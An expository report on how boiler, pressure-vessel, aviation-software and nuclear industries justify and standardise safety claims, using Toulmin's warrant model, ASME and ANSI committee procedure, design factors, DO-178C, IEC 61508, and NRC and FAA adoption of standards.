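# How safety-critical industries come to accept the reasoning behind safety claims, and what frontier AI lacks

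## What a warrant is and what it means for a field to accept one

Aviation, nuclear power, rail and the process industries (chemicals, oil and gas) are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill many people. A company in one of these industries usually has to give reasons for believing that an aircraft, reactor or signalling system is safe before putting it into service. Those reasons include evidence, such as test results, calculations and service records, and a rule for drawing conclusions about safety from that kind of evidence. Engineers write down the rule far less often than the evidence. The older industries have found several ways to get such rules accepted, most of them over decades. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them, now make safety claims too, but their field is much younger.

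Several kinds of document recur in this report. A standard sets out technical requirements or methods, and a consensus standard is one that a committee of interested parties has agreed under published rules for balance, comment and voting. A code of practice describes a recognised way to meet a duty and usually allows others, though American engineers also use "code" for certain standards that legislatures write into law. Guidance explains how to satisfy a requirement and is not normally binding. A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step, why the evidence justifies treating a system as acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. This definition closely follows the one Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra give in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, based on their work at the British consultancy Adelard. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links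 the rise of safety cases to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases for frontier AI are recent, and people dispute what they can establish.

### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to describe how people justify an assertion when somebody challenges it. He thought the traditional division of arguments into premises and conclusion was too coarse. He based his model on the law court, where a statute, a witness's testimony and a plea of extenuating circumstances clearly serve different functions.

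Suppose an engineer claims that a steel pressure vessel, a closed tank that holds gas or steam, is safe to operate at its working pressure. A colleague asks for her evidence. She replies that her team filled the vessel with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, and that the vessel neither leaked nor deformed. These facts are her data. The colleague can accept all of them and still ask why they show that the vessel is safe in service. More readings from the same test would not help, because he could ask the same question about those. She needs a general statement that a vessel of this type may be taken to be safe at its working pressure if it has held one and a half times that pressure. Toulmin called such a statement a warrant.

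This warrant falls short of certainty, so her claim should include a qualifier, a word such as "presumably" that shows how strongly the data support it. The warrant also has exceptions, which Toulmin called conditions of rebuttal. Corrosion may have thinned the wall since the test, or repeated pressure cycles may grow a crack that was too small to matter when the vessel was tested. The colleague may also challenge the warrant itself. She must then supply backing, the facts, experience or authority that justify trusting the warrant. She might cite the mechanics of steel, the service records of vessels that passed the same test, or the committee that set the test multiple and the design factors (the margins of strength that a vessel must have).

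The pressure test and an inspection for corrosion bear on the claim in different ways. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains that a datum creates a presumption by itself, whereas a fact that rules out an exception only protects a presumption that already exists. A clean inspection without a pressure test would therefore not license the claim. The engineer does not have to rule out every conceivable exception, because that demand would paralyse reasoning, as *Good Reasoning on the Toulmin Model* (Hitchcock, 2005) argues. On Hitchcock's account, she must know of no exception in this case, and must look harder for one as the consequences of missing it get worse.

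Safety engineers adopted much of this scheme but lost some of it. In Adelard's notation for safety cases, as Bishop and colleagues describe it, Toulmin's data become "evidence", while the warrant and its backing merge into a single element called "argument". This simplifies the diagram, but it also makes it easier to state a rule without saying why anyone should believe it.

### Why the warrant is not one more premise

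A warrant is a rule, and here it covers every vessel of the type. Engineers can therefore check it against other vessels, and a burst vessel in another plant can count against it. The philosopher David Hitchcock argues in *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) that treating the warrant as a premise the engineer left out misses what is distinctive in Toulmin's idea. Adding the premise "if this vessel held one and a half times its working pressure, then it is safe" would make the argument formally valid, but that premise concerns only one vessel and restates the step the colleague was questioning.

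The rule could cover vessels of this design and grade of steel, all welded steel vessels, or all metal vessels. Any of these versions would license the engineer's step. Hitchcock sees little point in asking which one she had in mind, and would ask instead whether any of them is justified. The narrowest may well have good backing even if the broadest has almost none.

Some critics doubt that anyone can tell data from warrants in practice. Hitchcock tried to do so in 50 arguments he sampled at random from books in a university library, and had no difficulty with 49. He was applying his own version of the theory, so the exercise shows that the distinction is usable, but it is weaker evidence that two independent reviewers would agree on which parts are data and which are warrants.

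The computer scientist John Rushby raises a more serious objection in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), where he regards Toulmin's influence on safety cases as unfortunate. In ordinary logic, one can check the reasoning separately from the subject matter, and Rushby wants to keep that separation. He argues that if subclaims merely suggest a conclusion, an assumption is missing, and nobody can estimate how much doubt it leaves because nobody has identified it. He would have engineers find the assumption and add it to the safety case. For the vessel, "unless the wall has corroded" would become a subclaim about wall thickness that engineers must support with a measurement.

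This seems good advice for the upper levels of a safety case. It does not remove the need for warrants, because Rushby accepts that the step from evidence to the first claim can never be deductive. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to treat the claim as settled, as in the pressure test, and a rule for what counts as strong enough is a warrant.

### Backing differs from field to field

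Toulmin held that arguments have much the same structure everywhere, but that the backing people accept varies with the subject. In three of his examples, repeated by Verheij, we may take a whale to be a mammal because of a system of classification, a Bermudan to be British because of statutes, and a Saudi to be a Muslim because of statistics on religious belief. The three warrants have similar wording, but a biologist, a lawyer and a demographer would defend them in different ways.

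The warrant for the pressure vessel has several kinds of backing. The physics rests on regularities in nature, and the service record provides statistical evidence. The choice of 1.5 times, when 1.4 or 1.6 might have done, is partly a collective decision. When these kinds of backing agree, nobody needs to ask which one justifies the warrant. Goodnight (1993) argues in *Legitimation Inferences* that when they conflict, the choice between them needs its own defence. His example is the US Senate's debate over John Tower, President George Bush's nominee for Secretary of Defense. Tower's supporters appealed to the tradition of deferring to a president's choice, while his opponents appealed to each senator's duty to judge for himself. No further fact about Tower could have settled which was the proper ground. Engineers face a similar problem with a vessel made from a new material when the calculations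 look favourable but there is no service record.

### Using a warrant and establishing one

Most arguments use a warrant that people already accept, but some try to establish a new one, and Toulmin found examples of these in scientific papers. Borrowing an analogy from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he compared using a warrant to travelling on an existing railway and establishing one to building a new line. A workshop that gives its hundredth vessel the water test is using an accepted warrant. A firm that wants to replace that test with ultrasonic scanning has to establish a new one, by showing how small a crack the scanner can find, how often it misses one, and what cracks of that size do in service.

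Hitchcock sees no sharp difference in kind here. In medicine, reviewers argue from clinical trials to a treatment guideline, and a physician then argues from the guideline to the treatment of one patient. Both argue from grounds to a claim, the reviewers at a higher level. This looks right as logic. The difference still matters to institutions, because separate groups usually do the two jobs, often years apart, and the physician does not repeat the reviewers' work.

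Mature industries mostly use warrants. Bishop and colleagues recall that safety justifications used to rest on compliance: a company showed that it had followed accepted practice, and everyone took this to imply adequate safety. They think this works well where technology is stable and experience is long, but less well where technology changes fast. Airliner software is an example of justification by compliance. DO-178C, the industry's guidelines, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, and a developer who has met them argues that this is enough. The developer need not show why meeting them would make software safe. Rushby points out that DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its own methods, which makes it hard to propose an alternative and prove it equivalent. He reported that, as of 2015, nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, although some had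 been traced to faulty requirements that the software had correctly carried out. He wrote of the industry's practices that "we do not really know why they are effective". The backing for this warrant is therefore chiefly a good record, which is weaker support for software that differs from the software that earned it.

### Practitioners, regulators and courts

To accept a warrant is to let people use it without fresh proof, and it matters who accepts it. Practitioners accept a warrant when they rely on it in daily work. A regulator accepts one when an inspector takes the test certificate without asking for the metallurgy behind it. A court accepts one when it uses the warrant to help decide a case. In one of Toulmin's examples, a court that has proof that a man drove at more than 30 miles per hour in a built-up area can find that he committed an offence.

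Official and professional acceptance can happen decades apart, and the history of American boilers, which Rushby recounts, shows that either can come first. Because steam boilers were exploding, Congress required hydrostatic tests (pressure tests with water) in the Steamboat Act of 1852. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers was founded in 1880 and issued its first complete boiler code in 1914, some six decades after the law recognized the test. Massachusetts based a law on the unfinished code in 1907, and other states followed once it was complete. South Carolina, however, passed no boiler law until 2005, so there the profession's complete code preceded official acceptance by 91 years.

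Suppose a vessel passes its test, the inspector accepts the certificate, and the vessel bursts two years later. A court hearing an injured worker's claim may ask whether the operator took reasonable care. If the operator knew that the wall was corroding, the test and certificate may not satisfy the judge, even though they satisfied the inspector.

Accepting a warrant does not make it true. For Hitchcock, good reasoning requires a justified warrant, but a justified warrant can turn out to be false, so people must stay ready to revise it. A warrant can also be correct for years before anyone has grounds to use it. Pinto (2006), in *Evaluating Inferences*, looks to reliability to explain why warrants have authority, and a committee can investigate whether a warrant is reliable but cannot make it reliable by voting.

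There is some evidence of this sort for boilers. British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade 1866–75 to 317 in 1886–95, and deaths from 636 to 185, even though manufacturers were running boilers at much higher pressures by the end. This is a good reason to trust the boiler practice of the time as a whole, but it is little evidence for the pressure test in particular, since contemporaries credited better design and operation and changes such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them.

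Accepting a complete safety case does not guarantee that its reasoning is sound. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 even though the type had a safety case. Hawkins cites the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, who found that the document had missed the key dangers and that proper care in preparing it would have saved the aircraft.

### Can a whole field be wrong?

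If backing varies from field to field, perhaps each field sets its own standards and outsiders have no basis for objecting. Toulmin left room for this worry. He observed that the members of a field must accept some warrants to assess arguments at all, but he left it unclear what could show that they had chosen badly.

The communication scholar Charles Willard took this idea furthest. Bermejo-Luque (2004) sets out his position, and rejects it, in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*. Willard treated fields as social groups whose standards are conventions with no deeper justification. On this view, any defence of a standard must appeal either to that same standard, which is circular, or to another one, which then needs its own defence. Nobody would then have a reason to prefer psychology to astrology, and outsiders could not judge any of a field's arguments. Applied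 to pressure vessels, this would mean that if all boiler engineers accept the test, they cannot be wrong to accept it.

Bermejo-Luque replies that fields supply truth-values, not standards of argument. She means that a field holds a stock of statements that its members have found to be true or false. A person with no medical training may be unable to say whether a certain gene mutation is associated with high blood pressure in the lungs. That person lacks information, which is available because physicians once had to find it out themselves. She adds that people also appraise plenty of everyday arguments that belong to no field. On her view, an argument is good if its reason and its warrant are true or highly plausible, regardless of who believes them. Boiler engineers could then all be wrong about the test, and burst vessels would be evidence that they were.

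Her reply to Willard uses an unusual definition. She takes a warrant to be the particular conditional, "if this vessel passed, it is safe", and treats the general rule as only a reason to believe it. If the general rule were the warrant, she argues, every warrant would need another to justify it, without end. Her definition is close to the reading that *Toulmin's Warrants* rejects, and it suits safety regulation badly, since an inspector needs a rule that also applies to the next vessel. But her reply doesn't need this definition, because a general rule can be reliable or unreliable just as a single conditional can be true or false.

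Two difficulties remain. Even when the information exists, outsiders may not be able to get it, because the companies that build and run a technology often hold most of the failure data. And calling something "safe" is only partly a factual claim. Whether the vessel will hold is a factual question, and an entire profession can get it wrong. But a society also has to decide how small the chance of a burst must be before people should work beside the vessel, and more test data will not settle that.

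## How committees turn engineering judgement into consensus standards

Committees chose the multiple for the water test on a pressure vessel, and they also decide how thick its wall must be. Mature industries often store warrants in published rules like these. In the United States, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the rules for boilers and pressure vessels. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits bodies such as ASME and approves their documents as American National Standards if the bodies have followed its procedural code, the *Essential Requirements*. ANSI writes no technical rules itself. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 edition of the code remained in force.

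### From a proposal to a published rule

Suppose a manufacturer wants ASME to allow thinner walls. It submits a proposal, as anyone may. A small group of volunteers who know the subject then studies the proposal and writes a draft. When a standards developer starts work on a new standard, it also sends ANSI a notice, which ANSI publishes so that people the standard would affect can join in or object early.

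The draft then goes to the committee that will vote on it. ANSI wants this committee to be balanced, so the developer sorts members into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. The usual benchmark for a safety standard is that no category holds more than a third of the seats. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels* (2015) opens with a statement that a balanced committee approved it.

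Consensus requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Under ANSI's benchmark, most of the committee must vote, and at least two-thirds of those voting for or against must approve. If 24 members of a committee of 30 vote for or against, 16 approvals are enough, even if the other eight vote against. Those eight should give their reasons, and the committee must consider each objection and answer it in writing. If an objector is not satisfied, the standards developer sends the objection and the answer to all members, who may then change their votes.

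Outsiders can object as well. ANSI announces the draft for public comment, usually for 30 to 60 days, and the committee has to answer these comments too. People who believe the developer treated them unfairly can appeal, first to the developer and then to ANSI. ANSI rules only on whether the developer followed the procedure, not on whether the standard's technical requirements are adequate.

After publication, users ask ASME what a rule means, and ASME replies with formal interpretations. It also issues "code cases", which permit a material or method that the main text does not yet cover. Under ANSI's rules, a developer normally has to revise or reaffirm a standard within five years. ASME publishes a new edition of its boiler code every two years.

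Much of this procedure is older than ANSI. According to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, the procedure for interpretations and cases dates from June 1915, and a committee of representatives from states and cities that were adopting the code dates from October 1916. In the foreword to the 1943 code, the Boiler Code Committee said that it published proposed rules in the magazine *Mechanical Engineering* and invited all interested parties to study them.

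There is reason to trust a rule that survives this process, because it has faced informed critics, some of whom would have lost money if it were wrong. But critics can only use what they know, so the ballot will not reveal a mistaken belief that every member shares.

### The boiler code and the number in the middle of it

In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. In its history of the boiler code, ASME counts the explosion among the failures that did most to show the need for boiler laws, and says the code was conceived in 1911. Rushby links the Massachusetts law of 1907 to an early version of the code, but if ASME's date is right, the law more probably influenced the code than drew on it. ASME published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915 as a single book of 114 small pages. The 2001 edition had more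 than 16,000 large pages, and over 800 volunteers now maintain the code.

The design factor on tensile strength is one of its central numbers. Tensile strength is the greatest stress that a steel can bear before it breaks, and the committee divides it by the design factor to get the allowable stress, the most that the designer may count on. A larger factor therefore means a thicker wall. For a cylindrical vessel the code gives the thickness *t* as

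*t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)*

where *P* is the internal pressure, *R* the inside radius, *S* the allowable stress and *E* the efficiency of the welded joint. Most of the formula follows from a balance of forces. Pressure tries to split the cylinder lengthwise with a force of 2*PR* for each unit of length, and two walls of thickness *t* resist it with 2*tS*, so *t* must be about *PR/S*. The term 0.6*P* is a small correction because the stress is not quite uniform through the wall.

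Take a steel with a tensile strength of 485 megapascals (MPa), a pressure of 2 MPa, a radius of 1,000 mm and a joint efficiency of 1. With a factor of 4, the allowable stress is 485/4, or 121.25 MPa, and the wall must be 2,000/(121.25 − 1.2), or about 16.7 mm thick. These are the results for the three factors that the code has used:

| Design factor | Allowable stress | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|
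| 5 | 97 MPa | 20.9 mm |
| 4 | 121 MPa | 16.7 mm |
| 3.5 | 139 MPa | 14.6 mm |

The same vessel thus needs about 30 per cent less wall thickness under the current factor than it did under the first.

### Why the factor fell

The factor was 5 until the Second World War, when the committee lowered it to 4. The immediate reason was a shortage of steel, according to Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder's 1998 guide to the code, part of which Oak Ridge National Laboratory reprinted in 2022. Bernstein and Yoder attribute the general decline in the code's margins to better methods of analysis, design and inspection, mandatory quality control from 1973 and long satisfactory experience.

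The second cut also had an economic motive. Most other countries set no comparable limit on tensile strength, so their manufacturers could build lighter vessels, which put American firms at a disadvantage abroad. In 1996 the code committees asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a research group closely associated with them, whether they could safely lower the factor. The resulting report, published in the Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998), covered burst tests, failure data, fatigue, fracture, fabrication, welding, inspection and foreign codes, and recommended a factor of 3.5. ASME first allowed the higher stresses through code cases in 1998 and put them into the main rules for ordinary pressure vessels from 1 July 1999.

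Commercial pressure prompted the question, and the council then had to find technical grounds for an answer. This order was better than the wartime one, in which the steel shortage seems to have determined the decision and the evidence came later. By then manufacturers had built vessels to a factor of 4 for half a century, and the record of those vessels became part of the case for 3.5.

In a later study of liquefied natural gas plants, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2017) judged 3.5 as safe as 4 for two reasons. The committee had kept another rule that caps the allowable stress at two-thirds of the yield strength, the stress at which steel begins to stretch permanently. It had also tightened the rules on toughness, the steel's resistance to cracking, because smaller flaws can crack a more highly stressed wall.

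"As safe" here means that the margin against yielding shrank but stayed above the 1.5 that the cap guarantees. A common plate steel with a tensile strength of 485 MPa yields at about 260 MPa, so the cap is 173 MPa and does not affect any of the three designs in the table. For this vessel, yield strength divided by allowable stress fell from 2.1 to 1.9 when the design factor went from 4 to 3.5. ASME lowered the water-test multiple for these vessels from 1.5 to 1.3 at the same time, so the new test stresses the thinner wall about as much as the old test stressed the thicker one, roughly 180 MPa.

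### What judgement each number carries

The design factor covers much that the designer does not calculate. Stress is higher where a pipe joins the shell or the end curves into the cylinder, but the ordinary rules do not require a detailed analysis of these places. ASME (1969) explained that the design factor and a set of design rules allowed for the higher stress instead. In 1968, ASME published a second set of rules for designers who do analyse the stresses in detail. The 1969 document explained the basis of those rules and described their aim as using knowledge in place of a larger factor that "really reflected lack of knowledge". The second set used a factor of 3, which ASME has since cut to 2.4.

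Joint efficiency is a judgement about inspection. For a good butt weld, the code allows an efficiency of 1 if an inspector has fully examined it, usually with X-rays, and 0.7 if nobody has. In the example, a wall designed with a factor of 3.5 and an unexamined weld would have to be 20.9 mm thick, the same as under the old factor of 5 with an efficiency of 1. Manufacturers can therefore use thicker steel in place of inspection, and the committee has set how much thicker it must be. Engineers also accept lower safety factors in return for stricter quality assurance more generally. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of nuclear components, which have a factor of only 3 but extensive controls on analysis, materials, fabrication and inspection in service.

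Some judgements are about how dangerous a calculated stress is, which depends partly on its cause. Steel can relieve a stress caused by uneven heating by deforming slightly, but it cannot relieve one caused by pressure this way, so the same number of megapascals may be acceptable in one case and dangerous in the other. ASME printed a table that assigns the stresses in most common situations to categories, so that designers would use the code writers' judgement instead of their own. This makes designs more consistent, but a mistake in the table would spread to every vessel designed with it.

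The construction rules stop applying once a vessel enters service, so other standards cover any later corrosion or cracking. A factor that is right for new vessels may also be wrong for old ones. In 2007, the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board reaffirmed that owners of existing vessels could not use the higher stresses that a factor of 3.5 allows. This seems right, since much of the support for 3.5 comes from better steel, welding and toughness, which an older vessel may not have.

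### Standards for software

A committee can check its formula for pressure vessels by asking a laboratory to burst samples and comparing the results. Software has no comparable strength to measure. It does not wear out, and it fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake in its design, so a program that has handled a million inputs correctly may fail on the next one. Standards for safety-critical software therefore concentrate on how people develop and check it.

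DO-178C, the airliner software guidelines that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011, bases its requirements on the harm that a failure could cause. Engineers assess the aircraft system, assign its software to one of five levels, and must meet that level's objectives. For some objectives, the person who checks the work must be independent of the person who did it.

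| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Most objectives concern plans, reviews, requirements and tests. One that applies only at Level A is modified condition/decision coverage, a measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised the code. Suppose a program permits reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. The developer must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The developer can do this with three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true.

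IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, starts from a numerical limit on how often a safety system may fail. Suppose a system shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. If dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years and the company will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years, the system may fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times as strict as the one before. For a system that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 allows a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and SIL 4 allows one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the shutdown system falls in SIL 3.

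Engineers can estimate how often valves and sensors break and work out whether the hardware meets the target, but they have no comparable failure rate for software mistakes. The standard instead provides tables that grade development techniques by SIL. For specifying what the software must do, for example, it makes no recommendation about formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must justify the omission to the assessor.

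The tables thus provide a warrant for connecting a set of techniques to a numerical target. Its backing is mostly the judgement of the people who wrote the tables. The design factor also involves a lot of judgement, but the committee could consult burst tests when it changed the factor from 4 to 3.5. Nobody has comparable measurements showing that the techniques for SIL 3 make software ten times as reliable as those for SIL 2.

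### Does following the process make software safe?

In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council committee chaired by the computer scientist Daniel Jackson concluded that following a prescribed process does not by itself show that software is dependable. It also reported a serious lack of reliable data on software failures and on how well different development methods work. The committee wanted developers to state explicitly what their software must achieve and to support those claims with evidence others can examine. It still thought a disciplined process necessary, partly because without one nobody can be sure that the evidence concerns the version of the software in use.

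*New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, also argues that the support for process requirements is statistical and mostly anecdotal, based on the share of products developed this way that turned out well. Few standards tell developers which evidence to produce about the product itself, or how good that evidence must be. Wassyng and colleagues once saw a safety argument whose main claim was in effect that the company had followed an accepted process. They treat modified condition/decision coverage as a partial exception, because it sets a requirement on the result of testing as well as on the activity.

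Statistical evidence can legitimately support a standard, and it is part of the case for the boiler code, but nobody has collected good statistics. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA make this point in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), a report on a workshop on assessing such standards. They argue that an industry relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is conducting an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if the industry gathers no data. A proper trial would be expensive because several teams would have to build the same system with and without the standard, and the failures of interest might take many years to appear.

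*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) describes how British analysts used automated tools to re-examine military aircraft software that had already been through certification. They found no discernible difference in the remaining anomalies between software at Levels A and B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. This suggests that the extra work at Level A does little to reduce anomalies. But it is not evidence against the standard as a whole, because the two levels share nearly all their objectives and the study included no aircraft software developed without those objectives.

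Rushby offers a partial defence. He thinks that DO-178C contains an unstated argument, which must have informed the committee's discussions, and he tries to recover some of it from the section on reviewing high-level requirements. On his reading, these reviews are meant to show that the software requirements match the system requirements. Two of the section's seven objectives support this directly, one by checking that nothing is missing or wrong and the other by checking that nothing is superfluous. One of the other five is that the requirements be verifiable. A verifiable requirement can still be wrong, so meeting this objective does not show that the two sets match. It does raise confidence in the other checks, because people can check clear, testable requirements more reliably.

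Holloway attempted the same for all of DO-178C in *Explicate '78* (2015). Such reconstructions make the standard look less arbitrary and give a developer who wants to use a new method a rationale to argue against. They cannot show that the committee had the same reasons, or how much each objective contributes.

The main defence of DO-178C is still the clean service record that Rushby reported in 2015. Airliners have flown enormous distances with software developed under these guidelines and their predecessors, and such a record would be surprising if the guidelines were badly deficient. The record is good evidence that the whole system of civil aviation software development works for the kinds of software it has produced so far.

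We cannot tell which part of that system produced the good safety record. The same companies also employ experienced engineers, change their designs cautiously, build in backup systems and investigate failures, and since nearly all of them follow the guidelines, there is no comparison group. The record is also weak evidence about mistakes in the requirements, which DO-178C leaves to other processes. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its requirements specified. When the tolerable failure rate is extremely low, even a flawless record may be too short to show that the rate has been met.

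### Forgotten reasons, interested firms and slow revision

Committees often publish a rule without the discussion that led to it. When the members retire, their successors are afraid to change a number because they do not know what it protects against. ASME's 1969 document is a good example of how to avoid this, but even the history of the boiler code has gaps. Bernstein and Yoder date the factor of 4 to the 1940s, while the Welding Research Council dates it to the 1950s. The difference may reflect a wartime measure that the committee later made permanent. The loss is more serious for software, because engineers have no formula or burst test to help them work out what an objective was for.

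The people who know most about boilers often work for firms that make, use or insure them, and balancing a committee's membership does not stop a few members from misusing its authority. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, the leading American maker of a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, faced a new competitor, Hydrolevel, whose version included a time delay. One of McDonnell & Miller's vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the relevant ASME subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to ASME about time delays, and the chairman then wrote the answer. The answer, sent on ASME's letterhead, implied that a device with a time delay was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

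No committee had voted on that letter. The scheme worked because interpretations got far less scrutiny than new rules, but customers treated both as equally authoritative. A rule change can attract the same suspicion. Fabricators and users of pressure vessels fund the research group behind the 3.5 recommendation, and both stood to save money from it. The recommendation may still be right, since a burst vessel is expensive for them too, but their financial stake is a good reason to want the burst tests and failure data published, so that people without a stake can check them.

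ANSI's rules forbid any single interest from dominating the development of a standard, but a standards developer normally doesn't have to check for dominance unless someone complains. Small firms and members of the public have the least time to attend meetings and are also the least likely to know when to complain.

Careful procedure takes time, and RTCA needed 19 years to replace DO-178B, which it published in 1992. ASME revises its code much faster, but other institutions may not keep up. In 2017 federal safety rules for liquefied natural gas plants still relied on the 1992 edition of the boiler code, and in 2022 pipeline rules cited editions from 2007. Oak Ridge explains that a manufacturer may put ASME's certification mark on a new vessel only if it follows the current edition, so complying with the regulation could mean satisfying requirements that ASME considered obsolete. Before the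 responsible agency could substitute the new edition, it had to establish that the result would be at least as safe. Oak Ridge's comparison of the 2007 and 2021 editions ran to more than 350 pages.

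## How regulators give a standard legal effect

A standard gains legal effect when a public authority attaches a consequence to following it or departing from it. ASME is a private society, so a new edition of its boiler code does not change the law. ASME can withdraw its certification mark from a manufacturer who ignores the code, but it cannot fine anyone or shut a plant. Authorities in the United States and the European Union give standards legal effect in four main ways, which differ in who has to prove what when a company wants to depart from a standard.

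### Writing the code into the regulations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, incorporates the ASME code by reference. Section 50.55a of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.55a) names a particular edition, and the parts it adopts bind reactor owners as if the NRC had printed them in full.

NRC engineers sit on ASME's committees alongside people from the companies they regulate, and the committees do not always decide in their favor. When the NRC has a serious concern about a clause, it adopts that edition of the code with a condition attached. According to the NRC's proposed rule *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026), some conditions are stricter than the code. Others excuse owners from clauses that research or experience has shown to be needlessly strict. Since 1999 the commission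 has required its staff to identify every part of a standard they leave out and justify the omission.

The NRC also reviews ASME's code cases. It lists the acceptable ones in regulatory guides, some with conditions, and incorporates those guides by reference too. A plant owner may use a listed case instead of the corresponding code clause. Another guide, which has no legal force, lists the cases that the NRC has not approved for general use.

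An owner who wants to depart from the code must get permission before the work begins. Under paragraph (z) of section 50.55a, the owner has to show that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the code would cause hardship without a compensating gain in safety. An owner who departs from the code without permission has broken the regulation, and the NRC can issue a notice of violation or a fine even if the unauthorised weld is sound.

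The rules have changed recently and may change again. The NRC's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021–2022 Code Editions* (2024) brought in the 2021 edition of the boiler code. In September 2025 the NRC (2025) added a guide to code cases that need no conditions, effective January 2026. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let owners request alternatives to more of the requirements in section 50.55a. The proposal is part of an overhaul that President Trump ordered in 2025, and it was still pending in late October 2026. At that time, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported the first major reactor rule completed under that order, which was on a different subject.

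### Accepting a standard as one way to comply

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft. Part 23 of its regulations covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. In 2016 the FAA replaced the detailed design rules in Part 23 with statements of the safety result they were meant to achieve, as Congress had told it to do in 2013. For example, one section now requires that an aeroplane have controllable stall characteristics and a clear stall warning. (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.) An engineer cannot tell from this requirement which manoeuvres to fly or how much roll is too much.

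Section 23.2010 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Accepted means of compliance*, requires an applicant to use a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, which may be a consensus standard. The FAA (2017) defines a means of compliance as a detailed design standard that, if met, achieves the safety intent of the regulation. The warrant is that an aeroplane that meets the standard satisfies the regulation. Once the FAA has accepted this warrant, applicants can rely on it if the standard suits their aeroplane.

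The applicant always has to prove that its aeroplane meets the standard. If it departs from the standard, it also has to identify each departure, propose an alternative and explain why the alternative achieves the purpose of the regulation. The law allows alternatives, but the FAA does not issue a certificate until it accepts the one proposed, and it warns that this may take extra time.

An alternative method that the FAA accepts may help only the company that proposed it, because the FAA does not share the method with others without the applicant's permission. The FAA does suggest offering the method to a standards committee. Otherwise, a competitor may have to argue the same point from the beginning.

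### One acceptance in detail

On 18 November 2026 the FAA accepted ASTM F3264-25 as a means of compliance with 65 sections of Part 23, as Ryan (2026), in *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*, reported. ASTM International is a standards body, and its committee on general aviation, in which the FAA takes part, wrote the document. F3264 refers the reader to several dozen more specialised standards, and the FAA decided on each of them separately. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) lists the changes it required. These are some of its decisions:

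| Standard | Subject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| F3062 | Engine installation | Accepted unchanged |
| F3083 | Emergency conditions and occupant safety | One clause rewritten |
| F3254 | Interaction of systems and structures | Words replaced with probabilities |
| F3061 | Systems and equipment | Tables refused, lightning clauses rewritten |
| F3239 | Electric propulsion | Considered project by project |

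The FAA accepted at least 30 of the standards without altering their substance, including those on fuel systems, flight controls and safety assessment. (It did replace "shall" with "must" wherever the word occurs.)

The FAA rewrote clause 4.1.6 of F3083, which covers engines and energy storage systems mounted behind and above the cabin. Its version requires their mounts to withstand a forward load of 18 g, or 18 times the weight they carry. In a crash, an engine in that position could otherwise break loose and come forward onto the occupants. *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) had already imposed the same wording on the 2020 edition of F3083. The FAA has now imposed it on the 2025 edition too, so the committee either disagrees with the change or has not yet gotten around to making it.

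In the change to F3254, a public body, the FAA, set the tolerable risk instead of leaving it to the committee. The committee had used the terms "remote" and "extremely improbable" in three of its figures. The FAA replaced "remote" with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and "extremely improbable" with 1 in 100 million for most small aeroplanes and 1 in a billion for the class with the most passenger seats.

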